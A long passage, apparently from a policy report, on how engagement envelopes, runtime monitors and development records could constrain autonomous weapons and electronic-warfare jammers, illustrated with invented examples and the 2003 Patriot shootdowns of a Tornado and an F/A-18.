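The limits must be enforced during a mission. The Lieber Institute describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the autonomy software as it runs and keeps it within validated limits. If necessary, the monitor triggers a fallback mode or returns control to a person. Some American developers already build such monitors to a published industry standard, ASTM F3269-21.

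A monitor on the hangar gun might read the clock, the barrel's bearing, a rain sensor, a light meter, the count of engagements and the operator's stop button many times a second. It would compare each reading with the authorised envelope and leave the firing circuit closed only while every reading was within limits. Otherwise it would open the circuit, sound an alarm and put the gun into approval mode.

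The monitor doesn't have to identify drones, so its program can be short, with written rules that an inspector can read and engineers can check exhaustively. The monitor should also have its own sensors where possible, since a fault in a shared sensor could cause errors in both the monitor and the classifier. Its limits need margins. For example, if the barrel turns at 60 degrees a second and the circuit takes a fifth of a second to open, the barrel will travel another 12 degrees, so the block has to begin at least that far from the road.

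The fallback needs as much thought as the limit. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Americans for Responsible Innovation recounts that the Army then kept launchers on standby, so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before the system could fire. Later a tactical director ordered the launchers back to ready, meaning only to prepare them, but the system had a target, another friendly aircraft, and engaged it automatically. The hangar gun's crew would need to know whether the gun, on returning to supervised mode, would immediately fire at anything already on its screen.

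A monitor's main weakness is that it can check only what it can sense. In August the clock, light meter and rain sensor may all give normal readings while the gun faces young gulls unlike any in the February tests. The gun is then outside its validated envelope, but it has no instrument that can detect the gulls' age. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that a system can go from reliable to disastrous performance without anyone knowing until the consequences appear. It gives the example of Maven, whose image recognition was trained on pictures of Afghanistan and was of little use when analysts applied it to Ukraine in 2022. They had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

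Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar images, but that is usually another trained model that makes errors. An enemy can also attack the monitor's sensors. A drone that receives false satellite signals may calculate that it is inside its permitted area when it is over a town. The Lieber Institute notes that validation is especially difficult where jamming can disrupt the weapon's sensors and decisions, so the monitor may be least reliable when the operator has lost contact with the weapon.

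Simple limits help with dangers that nobody can measure. If a gun returns to approval mode every four hours unless an officer checks the sky and renews the permission, someone has a chance to notice the gulls. A cap of six engagements limits the damage if nobody notices them.

### Three hard cases

A medical helicopter flies towards the airfield while the gun is in supervised mode. The law protects medical aircraft, so shooting at this one is outside the lawful envelope however well the gun is working. The authorised envelope can require that no crewed aircraft is within five kilometres, the limit of the radar's range. At 60 metres a second, the helicopter takes 50 seconds to get from there to the edge of the gun's range, which gives the monitor plenty of time to switch modes. But a helicopter taking off from the runway is within the gun's range from the start, so air traffic control has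 to tell the gun crew before it takes off.

Approval mode reduces the danger but does not remove it. In the invented tests, weights 7 scored three of 40 banking helicopters as drones, and operators approved four of 30 false alerts. If operators approved helicopters at the same rate, about one banking pass in 100 would end in a shot. Operators would probably do better with a large, noisy aircraft, but the air force should not rely on that. It could block fire in the helicopter's direction, as it does for the road, and accept that a drone might get through behind the helicopter.

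A surrendering crew is a harder case. Suppose the army has moved a gun to the front and authorised it to fire at armoured vehicles. A vehicle stops, its hatches open and the crew climb out with their hands up. Anyone who is clearly surrendering is protected from attack, but the vehicle still matches the target description, and the place and time are correct. Engineers might train a model to recognise a white flag, but the crew might wave a shirt or nothing at all, and as Boulanin and colleagues point out, the weapon would still lack a person's ability to adapt to what is happening.

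The situation has left *L*, but nothing the gun can sense has changed, so the situation is still in *A*. A commander can guard against this by having someone watch each vehicle, with enough time to stop the shot, or by limiting the gun to targets without people in them. More generally, if neither the weapon nor its crew can detect a fact on which the law depends, the commander has to draw the envelope so that the fact is very unlikely to arise.

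The last case is an order to engage any military vehicle, anywhere in the theatre, until the end of the war, as often as necessary, in all conditions, with an operator on call. It has an entry under every heading and might even satisfy the American clause, if that is what the commander intends. But it rules out almost nothing the weapon could otherwise do. A reviewer can expose such an envelope by asking for examples of situations within the weapon's reach in which it must not fire, and for the tests that support letting it fire in the others. At 2,995 trials for each combination of conditions, an order covering a whole theatre would need more trials than any test centre could run.

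### Whether a commander can judge proportionality in advance

Even with a narrow, tested and well-monitored envelope, someone must still judge proportionality by weighing the expected civilian harm against the anticipated military advantage. With an autonomous weapon, the last person to make any decision may be the commander who activated it.

The case for allowing this starts from the rule's wording. The rule compares "expected" harm with "anticipated" advantage, so people always apply it before they know the result. An officer who fires a missile with a 20-minute flight has also judged in advance. An envelope can make the judgement easier by limiting the worst that could happen. Suppose the hangar gun may fire only over closed water, at no more than six drones, with no boat within a kilometre. The commander can compare the greatest harm expected under those limits with the smallest advantage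 that shooting down one drone would bring. If that harm would not be excessive even against that advantage, no engagement inside the envelope would be disproportionate, and nobody needs to repeat the comparison for each shot.

CNAS reaches a similar position. It considers the human role fulfilled if the weapon's choice of target is part of a sequence that follows directly from a person's deliberate decision to make a lawful attack. That person must also know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.

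Boulanin and colleagues explain why many lawyers are unconvinced. Civilian lives and military advantage are different kinds of value, and no number sets how much military advantage justifies a given loss of civilian life. People have to weigh them in a particular context, which can change after the weapon is activated. At 10:00 the airfield may be full of loaded transport aircraft, and a drone overhead could kill dozens of people. By 13:00 the aircraft have gone, and destroying the same drone achieves much less. The envelope hasn't changed, but a risk to a fishing boat that was acceptable at 10:00 may be excessive at 13:00.

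The duty to call off an excessive attack also continues after the weapon is activated. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target description is in danger. On that view, the commander can make one judgement for the whole period but must make sure it stays correct. Others hold that an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The judgement would then seem to be required at a moment when perhaps no person is making decisions, which is a bigger problem for the method of judging in advance.

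The objection is right about difficult comparisons, but some comparisons are easy. Over closed water with no boats, the expected civilian harm is close to zero, and the commander can see that it is not excessive without deciding how many lives an aircraft is worth. Boulanin and colleagues themselves accept that a user may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching the description will be a lawful target, as with warships or incoming missiles. They contrast these with a bridge, which is a military objective only while its use or location makes it one.

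CAPTOR, a mine the US Navy fielded in 1979, was an unusually easy case. It lay in deep water, did not attack surface ships and released a torpedo only when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. According to CNAS, there were no civilian objects at that depth for it to hit, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were.

This suggests that an envelope should not be so wide that a single advance permission covers situations in which a commander would judge proportionality differently. For drones over the closed water, that judgment is likely to stay the same all morning. Over the public road, it depends on whether a school bus is passing, so the commander has to leave the road out of the envelope or have someone decide at the time.

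## Records and envelopes for electronic warfare systems

A jammer's signal reaches every receiver in range tuned to the same frequency, including those the operator did not mean to affect. Armed forces have long managed this problem by agreeing in advance who may transmit on which frequencies, so electronic warfare already has something close to an engagement envelope. It also has an established procedure for updating software, but newer systems may bypass most of that procedure.

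### How a system identifies a signal

Before a mission, a crew loads a mission data file into the aircraft's electronic warfare system. The file lists known emitters, such as radars, with a description of each one's signal and the response to it. In flight, a receiver measures features of each incoming signal, such as its frequency and pulse rate, and the software looks for a matching entry. If it finds one, it can warn the pilot or start the listed response, which may be electronic attack.

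Library entries can overlap. In a hypothetical library, a missile radar transmits between 9.1 and 9.3 gigahertz and sends 1,000 to 1,100 pulses a second. A fishing boat's navigation radar transmits between 9.2 and 9.5 gigahertz and sends 800 to 2,000 pulses a second. A signal at 9.25 gigahertz with 1,050 pulses a second fits both entries, so the engineers need another measurement or a rule about which emitter to assume. A rule that treats every such signal as a missile radar protects the aircraft but also jams some fishing boats, though an inspector can at least find and read the rule.

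Engineers can reduce overlaps by tailoring the file to a region. According to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), this usually leaves fewer threats in the system's memory, which shortens processing and makes the display less ambiguous. But if a radar deleted from the file turns up anyway, the system may mistake it for something else. The region is therefore part of the file's validated envelope, and the record should include it.

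### How engineers update the file

American doctrine divides reprogramming into four phases. Intelligence staff first collect data on an unexpected signal and decide whether it shows a real change in an enemy system or comes from a malfunctioning radar or a fault in the equipment that recorded it. Engineers then assess how the change affects their own equipment and send commanders a "system impact message", which often recommends a response. The service that uses the equipment decides how to respond. It usually considers a change of tactics first, such as avoiding the radar, because new software takes time. In the third phase, engineers create the change and check it in simulations, on a laboratory bench or on a test range. In the fourth, units load the change into their equipment.

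These phases already produce much of a development record, and each gives somebody a chance to object, but they are slow. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad et al., 2023), a RAND study, concluded that the US Air Force needs to reprogram its electronic warfare systems within seconds to minutes to counter the most advanced threats, much faster than its existing process was designed for.

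The Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which reprograms electronic warfare systems, has sped up its cycle for testing and deploying new waveforms (the patterns of transmitted signals), according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). A faster cycle means more versions for record-keepers to track.

Early in 2026, TWZ's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* described a flight test of AI that identifies signals for the F-35 fighter. The pilot saw results from both the aircraft's existing system and the new one. After each mission, the team downloaded and processed the data to improve the next flight. Automated tools reportedly cut reprogramming to minutes, but it is unknown how long engineers took to get the data and return the update to an aircraft. Running the two systems side by side produces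 useful evidence because engineers can investigate each disagreement. The development record should keep those disagreements, even when the new system was right.

### When a model composes the response

Cognitive electronic warfare uses machine learning to handle signals that the library does not cover. *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* (Haigh, 2026) describes a cognitive radio system as one that understands and predicts its surroundings, makes decisions towards a goal, and learns from its actions during the mission with minimal human supervision. A system may have only some of these abilities, and they affect the record differently.

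A model that only classifies unfamiliar signals is similar to the hangar gun's classifier. An older system would display "unknown", but this model gives its best guess and a score, and testers can measure how often the guess is wrong on signals they have recorded. The results may not carry over to other equipment. *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, from the American research contractor SwRI, notes that models working directly on waveforms are highly sensitive to variations in hardware and surroundings. The validated envelope should therefore specify the receiver as well as the model's weights.

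If a model also composes responses, testers cannot try them all before the mission, because some do not exist yet. But a monitor like the hangar gun's could measure the frequency, power, direction and duration of each transmission and cut off any that exceeded set limits, whatever the model had commanded. These limits are easier to enforce than a rule against shooting at gulls, because instruments can measure all four quantities. The monitor could not check whether the model had identified the right emitter.

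Learning in flight is the hardest case. The four phases happen within seconds, without the people who would otherwise check whether the signal was genuine and the response was safe. An enemy could transmit misleading signals for the system to learn from. Two aircraft that took off with the same software could also land with different versions.

According to TWZ, the processing in the F-35 test took place between missions. This is probably best for now, because each new version is a file that someone can test, number and reject. If threats eventually make learning in flight necessary, crews should save the learned version for study and restore the approved one after landing.

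### An envelope for a jammer

Suppose the air force at the invented airfield adds a jammer beside the hangar gun to break the radio links between small drones and their pilots. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list space, time, frequency, power and waveform as the dimensions in which commanders can control spectrum use. An engagement envelope also needs to limit the class of emitter and the effects on bystanders, and to specify the human role.

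| Condition | Limit for the jammer (invented) |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Two bands used by the expected drones. Never satellite navigation, air traffic or emergency bands. |
| Power | No more than is necessary to affect a drone 2 km away |
| Direction | A 60-degree sector facing the sea |
| Duration | 20 seconds per engagement, at most ten engagements an hour |
| Class of emitter | Drone control links in library 12. The operator decides about unknown signals. |
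| Bystanders | No crewed aircraft within 10 km and no boats in the sector |
| Human role | An operator watches and can switch the jammer off |

Power and direction together largely determine the area affected. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. The distance *r* at which the jammer disturbs a given receiver therefore grows with the square root of its power *P*, and the area of the circle around it grows in proportion to its power:

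*r* ∝ √*P*, so π*r*² ∝ *P*

If receivers are spread evenly, doubling the power doubles the number affected. A 60-degree beam with the same reach covers a sixth of a full circle, though real antennas leak some energy sideways and backwards. Buildings and hills may shelter receivers on the ground but give an aircraft overhead little protection.

The jammer cannot detect all the bystanders. It can detect a ship's radar, which transmits, but not a satellite navigation receiver, which only receives signals. The monitor could record every transmission as within limits while a rescue helicopter was losing its position in fog. Commanders therefore need to find out in advance who depends on which signals. In the Joint Chiefs' template for a spectrum plan, staff are to describe how neutral countries use the spectrum, including for air traffic control, emergency services, broadcasting, navigation and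 mobile phones.

Hospitals are hard to protect this way because they depend on many signals, some indirectly. In January 2007, a US Navy training exercise in San Diego accidentally disrupted satellite navigation signals around the harbour for about two hours, and pagers at a hospital reportedly stopped working. Protecting only the ambulance radio channel would not have prevented the pager failure.

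The American military's centre for navigation warfare aims to preserve civil satellite navigation for noncombatants outside areas of military operations. A civilian airport inside such an area relies on the legal rules on proportionality and precaution, and on any limits the local commander sets.

### The joint restricted frequency list

American forces already keep a joint restricted frequency list, which has three categories of frequencies that their own jammers should avoid or treat with care. Staff at a joint headquarters compile the list from requests by the operations, intelligence and communications staffs and by subordinate commands.

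| Category | Frequencies | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Friendly or international frequencies of lasting importance, such as those for air defence warnings | Never jam deliberately |
| Protected | Those that friendly forces need for a particular operation | Avoid jamming while the operation needs them |
| Guarded | Enemy frequencies that intelligence staff are listening to | Jam only if the benefit outweighs the lost intelligence |

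*EW Estimate and Annex*, an undated US Army training text, gives the medical evacuation frequency as another example of a taboo frequency.

The list works as an envelope because users settle their conflicts through it before anyone transmits. A jamming crew may want to silence an enemy radio that an intelligence officer wants to keep hearing. If the frequency is in the guarded category, they have to compare the benefits of jamming and listening. Units also request permission to transmit, so the jammer at the airfield would need authorisation for its two bands and would also have to avoid the listed frequencies.

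Despite the word "never", the restrictions have exceptions. Under the 2020 doctrine, the officer coordinating use of the spectrum can lift a restriction if the benefit of the attack exceeds the immediate importance of the information to friendly forces. That test does not mention civilians, although the law of armed conflict still protects them. The self-protection of friendly forces also "has priority over all controls". This is understandable for a pilot with a missile approaching, but it creates a problem if a model decides what counts as an attack. If a classifier mistakes a fishing boat's radar for a missile radar, the self-protection rule could override the restrictions meant to contain such mistakes.

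For an autonomous jammer, the air force could restrict this override to signals that match a tested library entry, and require an operator to decide on any others. It could also load the list into the monitor with an expiry time. If the link to headquarters fails and the list expires, the jammer would fall back to a narrower set of frequencies instead of continuing to use an outdated list.

### What the record should add

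Besides the usual contents, the development record for a jammer should include each library version, the region and mission engineers tailored it for, and the tests supporting each response. The operating log should show what happened in each engagement. This invented log entry covers one morning's jamming at the airfield.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Library | Version 12, tailored to this coast |
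| Restricted list | 09:00 edition, expires at 15:00 |
| Signal met | 10:42, over the sea. Matched drone link 7 with a score of 0.88. Recording kept. |
| Response chosen | Library response 3, for 14 seconds, within the limits on power and direction. The drone fell into the sea. |
| Changes in the field | A technician had widened entry 7 the day before, after the jammer missed a drone. Test centre not yet informed. |
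| Learning during use | None. The weights match the approved version. |
| Interference reports | 10:55, village clinic: wireless patient monitors lost their connection for about 15 seconds. |

The last row would be easy to forget because the jammer cannot record it. The beam pointed out to sea and the monitor detected no fault, but some energy may have leaked towards the village. The clinic's complaint is the only sign of this, so the air force needs to give civilians a telephone number and match their reports to the log. The technician's change also needs attention, because a wider entry catches more drones but may also match the radio in a fishing boat's remote-controlled winch.

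If the system had learned during use, the log would need to include the weights before and after, the signals it learned from and the time of each change.

Recording everything is impractical because a receiver that takes 100 million samples a second, at four bytes each, produces 400 megabytes a second, or 1.44 terabytes an hour. Recording ten seconds around each engagement takes four gigabytes, which is manageable. The air force should also keep a random sample from quiet periods, because recordings of engagements alone would miss any drones that the jammer failed to detect.

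### Why these records are hard to share

An enemy that learns the contents of a mission data file can tell which of its signals the other side has collected and which have been missed. It can then change a radar's signal so that a response that took months to develop no longer works. The guarded frequencies on a restricted frequency list are similarly sensitive because they show the enemy which of its radios are being overheard.

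Even general discussion of the subject is restricted. Robins Air Force Base's draft *2026 EWA Conference Program* (2026) marks talks on rapid adaptation, synthetic data and advanced testing as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government may not release freely. Allies exchange some data, for instance through the NATO Emitter Database, but a country has more reason to protect its prepared responses than such data.

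But many of the people affected by jamming do not need those secrets. An air traffic controller needs to know which bands the jammer may use, at what times and over what area, but not which drone it is likely to encounter. The air force could give civil authorities the jammer's limits and a contact for complaints, and let cleared inspectors check the monitor against those limits. The signal library and the responses could stay with a much smaller group. If even the limits were published, an enemy could move its drones to a band that the jammer is not allowed to use. But the air force can withhold the permitted drone bands from the public and still promise not to jam emergency channels.

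### The exemption for non-lethal force

Secrecy makes independent review within government more important, but American policy may exempt autonomous jammers from the most senior review. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive exempts from this review autonomous weapons that use "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" (equipment), as long as the use is "in accordance with" Directive 3000.03E. An exempt jammer still needs testing, a legal review and ordinary approval, but unlike an exempt gun that defends a base, it does not need an operator to supervise it.

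The cited document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), which is still listed among the directives in the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*. The directive does not apply to certain electronic warfare capabilities, including jamming, radio-frequency countermeasures and electronic warfare reprogramming, so the exemption refers jammers to a policy that does not cover them.

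On a strict reading, a jammer cannot act "in accordance with" a policy that does not cover it, so an autonomous jammer needs senior review. On a looser reading, jammers remain exempt because the policy sets no requirements for them to violate. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 gave electronic attack as an example of an exempt use and cited an older policy on non-lethal weapons. Five months later, a new policy replaced the older one and excluded jamming. In 2023, officials updated the citation and dropped the example, perhaps to narrow the exemption or perhaps only to tidy the text.

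A flow chart in the 2023 directive supports the looser reading. Its test is whether the weapon applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, and it omits the reference to the other policy. The chart is only an aid, so it does not settle the matter. Officials who document why a jammer is exempt should state which reading they used.

There is a good case for exempting most jammers from senior review. Jamming usually stops when the operator switches it off, and jamming a radar instead of bombing it may save lives. Senior review would also fit badly with reprogramming, because a substantial change in expected enemy countermeasures can require a new review, and those countermeasures change constantly in electronic warfare. Three senior officials could spend much of their time reviewing library updates while aircraft flew with outdated libraries.

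The argument against the exemption is that non-kinetic force can still lead to deaths. A jammed drone carrying explosives may fall on a road, and switching off the jammer will not undo the harm. In May 2012, while North Korea was jamming satellite navigation in the area around Incheon, South Korea, a drone helicopter being tested nearby crashed into its control vehicle and killed an engineer. Accounts attribute the crash to both the loss of signal and the operators' response to it.

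Calling the force "non-lethal" does little to exclude cases in which people could die, because the 2013 policy classifies weapons by their design and main use and accepts that non-lethal weapons may still kill. Limiting targets to equipment does not exclude these cases either, since an attack on an aircraft's navigation receiver could endanger passengers.

CSIS expects battle-management software to eventually choose between physical weapons and non-kinetic ones such as jammers. The flow chart's exemption requires that a system apply only non-lethal force, so software that could also launch a missile would not qualify. But a separate jammer that blinds an air defence radar so that the missile can get through might qualify, even though it is part of the same attack.

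A narrower exemption would resolve most objections on both sides. Jammers that protect an aircraft or ship with tested library responses against military radars could remain exempt. Autonomous jammers that compose responses, learn during use or may affect civilian navigation and emergency channels would need senior review. Senior officials would approve the limits on frequency, power, direction and duration, along with the monitor that enforces them. Engineers could update responses within those limits without further approval. The overdue update to Directive 3000.09 could make this change, and it should at least specify whether the exemption covers jamming.

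## How the services of one country agree on an envelope

Armed forces have orders for missiles and guns that resemble the frequency lists protecting friendly radios. An army crew may be unable to tell its own air force's jets from the enemy's on radar, so the services agree beforehand on who may fire at what, where and when. Together these orders set many of the limits that an authorised envelope would set. They failed twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet over Kuwait and then an American jet over Iraq.

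### One engagement from plan to shot

Suppose the forces of Country A at the invented airfield follow the American procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017). A new edition appeared in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so some details may have changed.

The joint force commander appoints an area air defence commander, normally from the service with the most air defence forces. Here that is an air force general, who also coordinates the army's two guns. The general writes an air defence plan, which includes the criteria for calling an aircraft friendly or hostile, and the joint force commander approves it. The rules of engagement usually come from higher up and might, for example, forbid firing across a border.

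The general also divides the airspace into weapon engagement zones, blocks in which one kind of weapon is normally assigned to engage threats. That weapon is the surface-to-air missile in a missile engagement zone and the fighter in a fighter engagement zone. A joint engagement zone uses both, which is appropriate only when commanders are confident that the missile crews will not target friendly fighters. A short-range zone around the runway is for the airfield's guns.

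An airspace control order lists the zones, their hours and the safe routes through them. In today's order, the rescue helicopter's outbound route follows the beach, below 100 metres. Ground commanders also use no-fire areas, where they forbid fire or its effects except with special permission or in self-defence. A no-fire area over the fishing village would rule out shots whose fragments might land there.

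Weapons control status is quicker to change. Under "free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "tight", they may fire only at targets identified as hostile, and under "hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. The airfield's status is tight, but the general can change it to hold for the few minutes the helicopter needs to take off.

At 11:20 an army gun's radar detects a small object over the sea. The object sends no identification reply and is not on a published route, so the control centre declares it hostile. The centre can order the crew to track the object and get ready, but the decision to shoot is separate and requires "engagement authority". American commanders normally keep this authority at a higher headquarters for enemy aircraft and delegate it to short-range crews for drones and cruise missiles, so the gun's crew fires without asking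 again.

These measures cover most of an engagement envelope, but they leave gaps that matter more when a machine selects the target.

| Part of the envelope | Existing measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Rules of engagement and identification criteria | Whether each weapon's software applies the criteria correctly |
| Area | Engagement zones and no-fire areas | Whether every weapon has the latest boundaries |
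| Time | Hours in the airspace control order | What a weapon does if an update fails to arrive |
| Number of engagements | Often only the supply of ammunition | When to stop and check for a repeated mistake |
| Surroundings | Safe routes and no-fire areas | Weather, and bystanders who do not know the routes |
| Human role | Engagement authority | Whether the weapon waits for consent or fires unless someone stops it |

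The word "autonomous" also causes confusion here. In American air defence doctrine, a unit operates autonomously when it has lost all communication with its headquarters and its commander must decide alone. A person in such a unit might still approve every shot.

### The settings in automatic modes

The Army's Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience, reports an explanation from an engineer at the main contractor. The engineer said the company had adapted the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A false alarm there was a tolerable risk and there was little else to hit, but Patriot operates at lower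 altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. By Hawley's account, the apparent success made the Army complacent. The mode was also mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence its decisions.

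The Navy's Aegis system offers finer control. Crews load "doctrine statements", which are rules for how the system treats a track with certain features. A hypothetical statement might order automatic fire at any track within 30 kilometres that is approaching faster than 300 metres a second and has not identified itself as friendly. The crew can change the numbers for each mission and restrict the rule to part of the sky. Such a statement is close to an authorised envelope in a form that a machine can follow.

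Phalanx is a ship's last defence, a radar-guided gun that can fire by itself at fast objects heading for the ship. It does not check whether they are friendly, so the crew has to keep friendly forces out of its way. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar-reflecting chaff released by the battleship Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri. Preventing this would have required a limit on what lay behind the target as well as on the target itself.

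### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 02:48 Kuwait time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq was beginning its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members. The Tornado had appeared on the Patriot battery's screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew checked for an identification reply, received none and fired in self-defence.

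The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry. Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

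Identification failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado carried a transponder that should have answered an encrypted signal called Mode 4. Ground crew had checked the transponder before take-off, but it had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery could not check it because nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes.

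The battery also lacked its own communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. As a result, the crew did not have the wider picture of the airspace, which might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but did not focus on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. According to the board, if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. They had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different parts of the process, but either way the crew had little time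 to question a system they had been trained to trust.

The services had also failed to coordinate their plans. The air headquarters in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while the land headquarters in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's batteries. Liaison officers linked the two headquarters. Even so, the published procedure for returning to base, which the Tornado followed, took it through airspace a Patriot battery could reach. Planners might have chosen another route if they had taken the batteries' positions into account.

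American investigators reached a narrower conclusion. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This is compatible with the British findings, but the crew's compliance offers little reassurance because the British board listed those rules among the causes.

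### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby as a precaution. Two days after the loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from central Iraq. A battery reported one of the jets as an Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command centre gave it the same label. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery itself. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". Patriot missiles then destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

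Agreement between two batteries is good evidence only if they make mistakes independently. Suppose each wrongly reports a missile once in 10,000 observations. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 100 million. But if the same cause usually misleads both, both may be wrong nearly once in 10,000, and the second report adds almost no evidence. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes such a cause. When Patriot radars positioned close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track, known as a "ghost track".

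Accounts of the final order differ. According to the official summary, as reported by The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge said only "Bring your launchers to ready", and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire. The investigators may have counted this as a launch order because it led to a launch. Either way, the standby rule limited the launchers only as long as everyone remembered which mode the software was in.

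An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews had done what they were trained to do. Central Command announced in December 2004 that it would discipline nobody.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did. Any criticism of the automatic mode has to take this into account, because people on the ground might have died if the engagements had been slower.

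But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. Patriots shot down two of them:

2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 1 in 20,500

Of the 11 American Patriot engagements, nine were against real missiles and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The error rate per sortie was low enough to look excellent in a test report, but the rate for flights near a battery was higher, because many sorties never came within a Patriot's range.

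A tenfold improvement would have reduced expected losses of friendly aircraft from 2 to 0.2. If such errors occur independently, the chance of at least one loss in a similar month would still be 1 − *e*^(−0.2), or about 18 per cent. It would take about 61,000 friendly passes without a mistake to show by tests alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate was below 1 in 20,500. When friends vastly outnumber enemies, restricting when the weapon may fire by itself is usually more practical than proving that its classifier is good enough.

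### What an envelope or a record would have caught

The failures fall into a few groups. An agreed envelope would have helped with some, and a shared development record would have helped with others.

| Failure | Agreed envelope | Shared development record |
|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Could have limited the target type to missiles Iraq was thought to have | Would have shown that the criteria were generic |
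| Tornado's transponder fault | Could have required more than a missing reply before firing | Might have revealed that the cockpit did not show every fault |
| Missing codes and equipment | Could have required consent from headquarters until both arrived | Little help |
| Return route within a battery's reach | Could have moved the route or restricted fire along it | Little help |
| Ghost tracks | Could have required confirmation from another kind of sensor | Would have warned crews, if someone had recorded earlier cases |
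| Misunderstood "ready" order | Could have kept launchers in semi-automatic mode | Operator trials might have exposed the confusion |

An envelope could have saved the Tornado in several ways. The Defense Science Board noted that the Patriots had no assigned task against aircraft. Their authorised targets were ballistic missiles and, in self-defence, anti-radiation missiles. The Tornado was therefore not an authorised target, but the classifier misidentified it as one. A limit on target type needs support from conditions that do not depend on the same classifier, such as the aircraft's route or the state of the battery's links.

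The right of self-defence makes such conditions harder to impose. American unit commanders always retain it, and a crew that believes a missile is about to hit will use it. A jammer's self-protection override raises the same problem. Commanders could preserve the right but require a crew with no Mode 1 codes to make one more check before trusting the symbol on its screen. If the missile were real, the extra check might get the crew killed. That risk was probably worth taking in March 2003, when many friendly aircraft were in the air, but it might not be against an enemy with plenty of anti-radiation missiles.

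The F/A-18 shootdown would have been harder to prevent with an envelope. The Patriot system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile, which was what the batteries were there to shoot down, and a missile over the battlefield was plausible. To exclude this engagement, commanders would have needed to know that the system could produce false missile tracks. An internal Army report later found that a battery in Jordan had seen such tracks before the invasion, but that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Those units could have learned of the problem in time from a shared record of incidents.

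Parts of a useful record did exist. Hawley found that a series of operational tests showed Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers never fully corrected the problem in software, and the information was not added to operators' training or procedures. The Army assumed that crews would compensate, without testing whether they could. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that Mode 4's poor performance in training exercises had never led to a robust fix.

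The Patriot failure of 1991 is an even clearer case. The system's software measured time less accurately the longer it ran, and after many hours it could look for an incoming missile in the wrong place. *Machine Failing* recounts that specialists knew this and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long. A Scud then hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The validated envelope should have included a maximum running time, and the crews should have known it.

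Both cases suggest that every known fault in the development record should lead either to a limit in the envelope or to an officer's signed acceptance of the risk. Under this rule, the entry "may confuse descending aircraft with anti-radiation missiles" would have required either an instruction to the crews in Kuwait or that signed acceptance.

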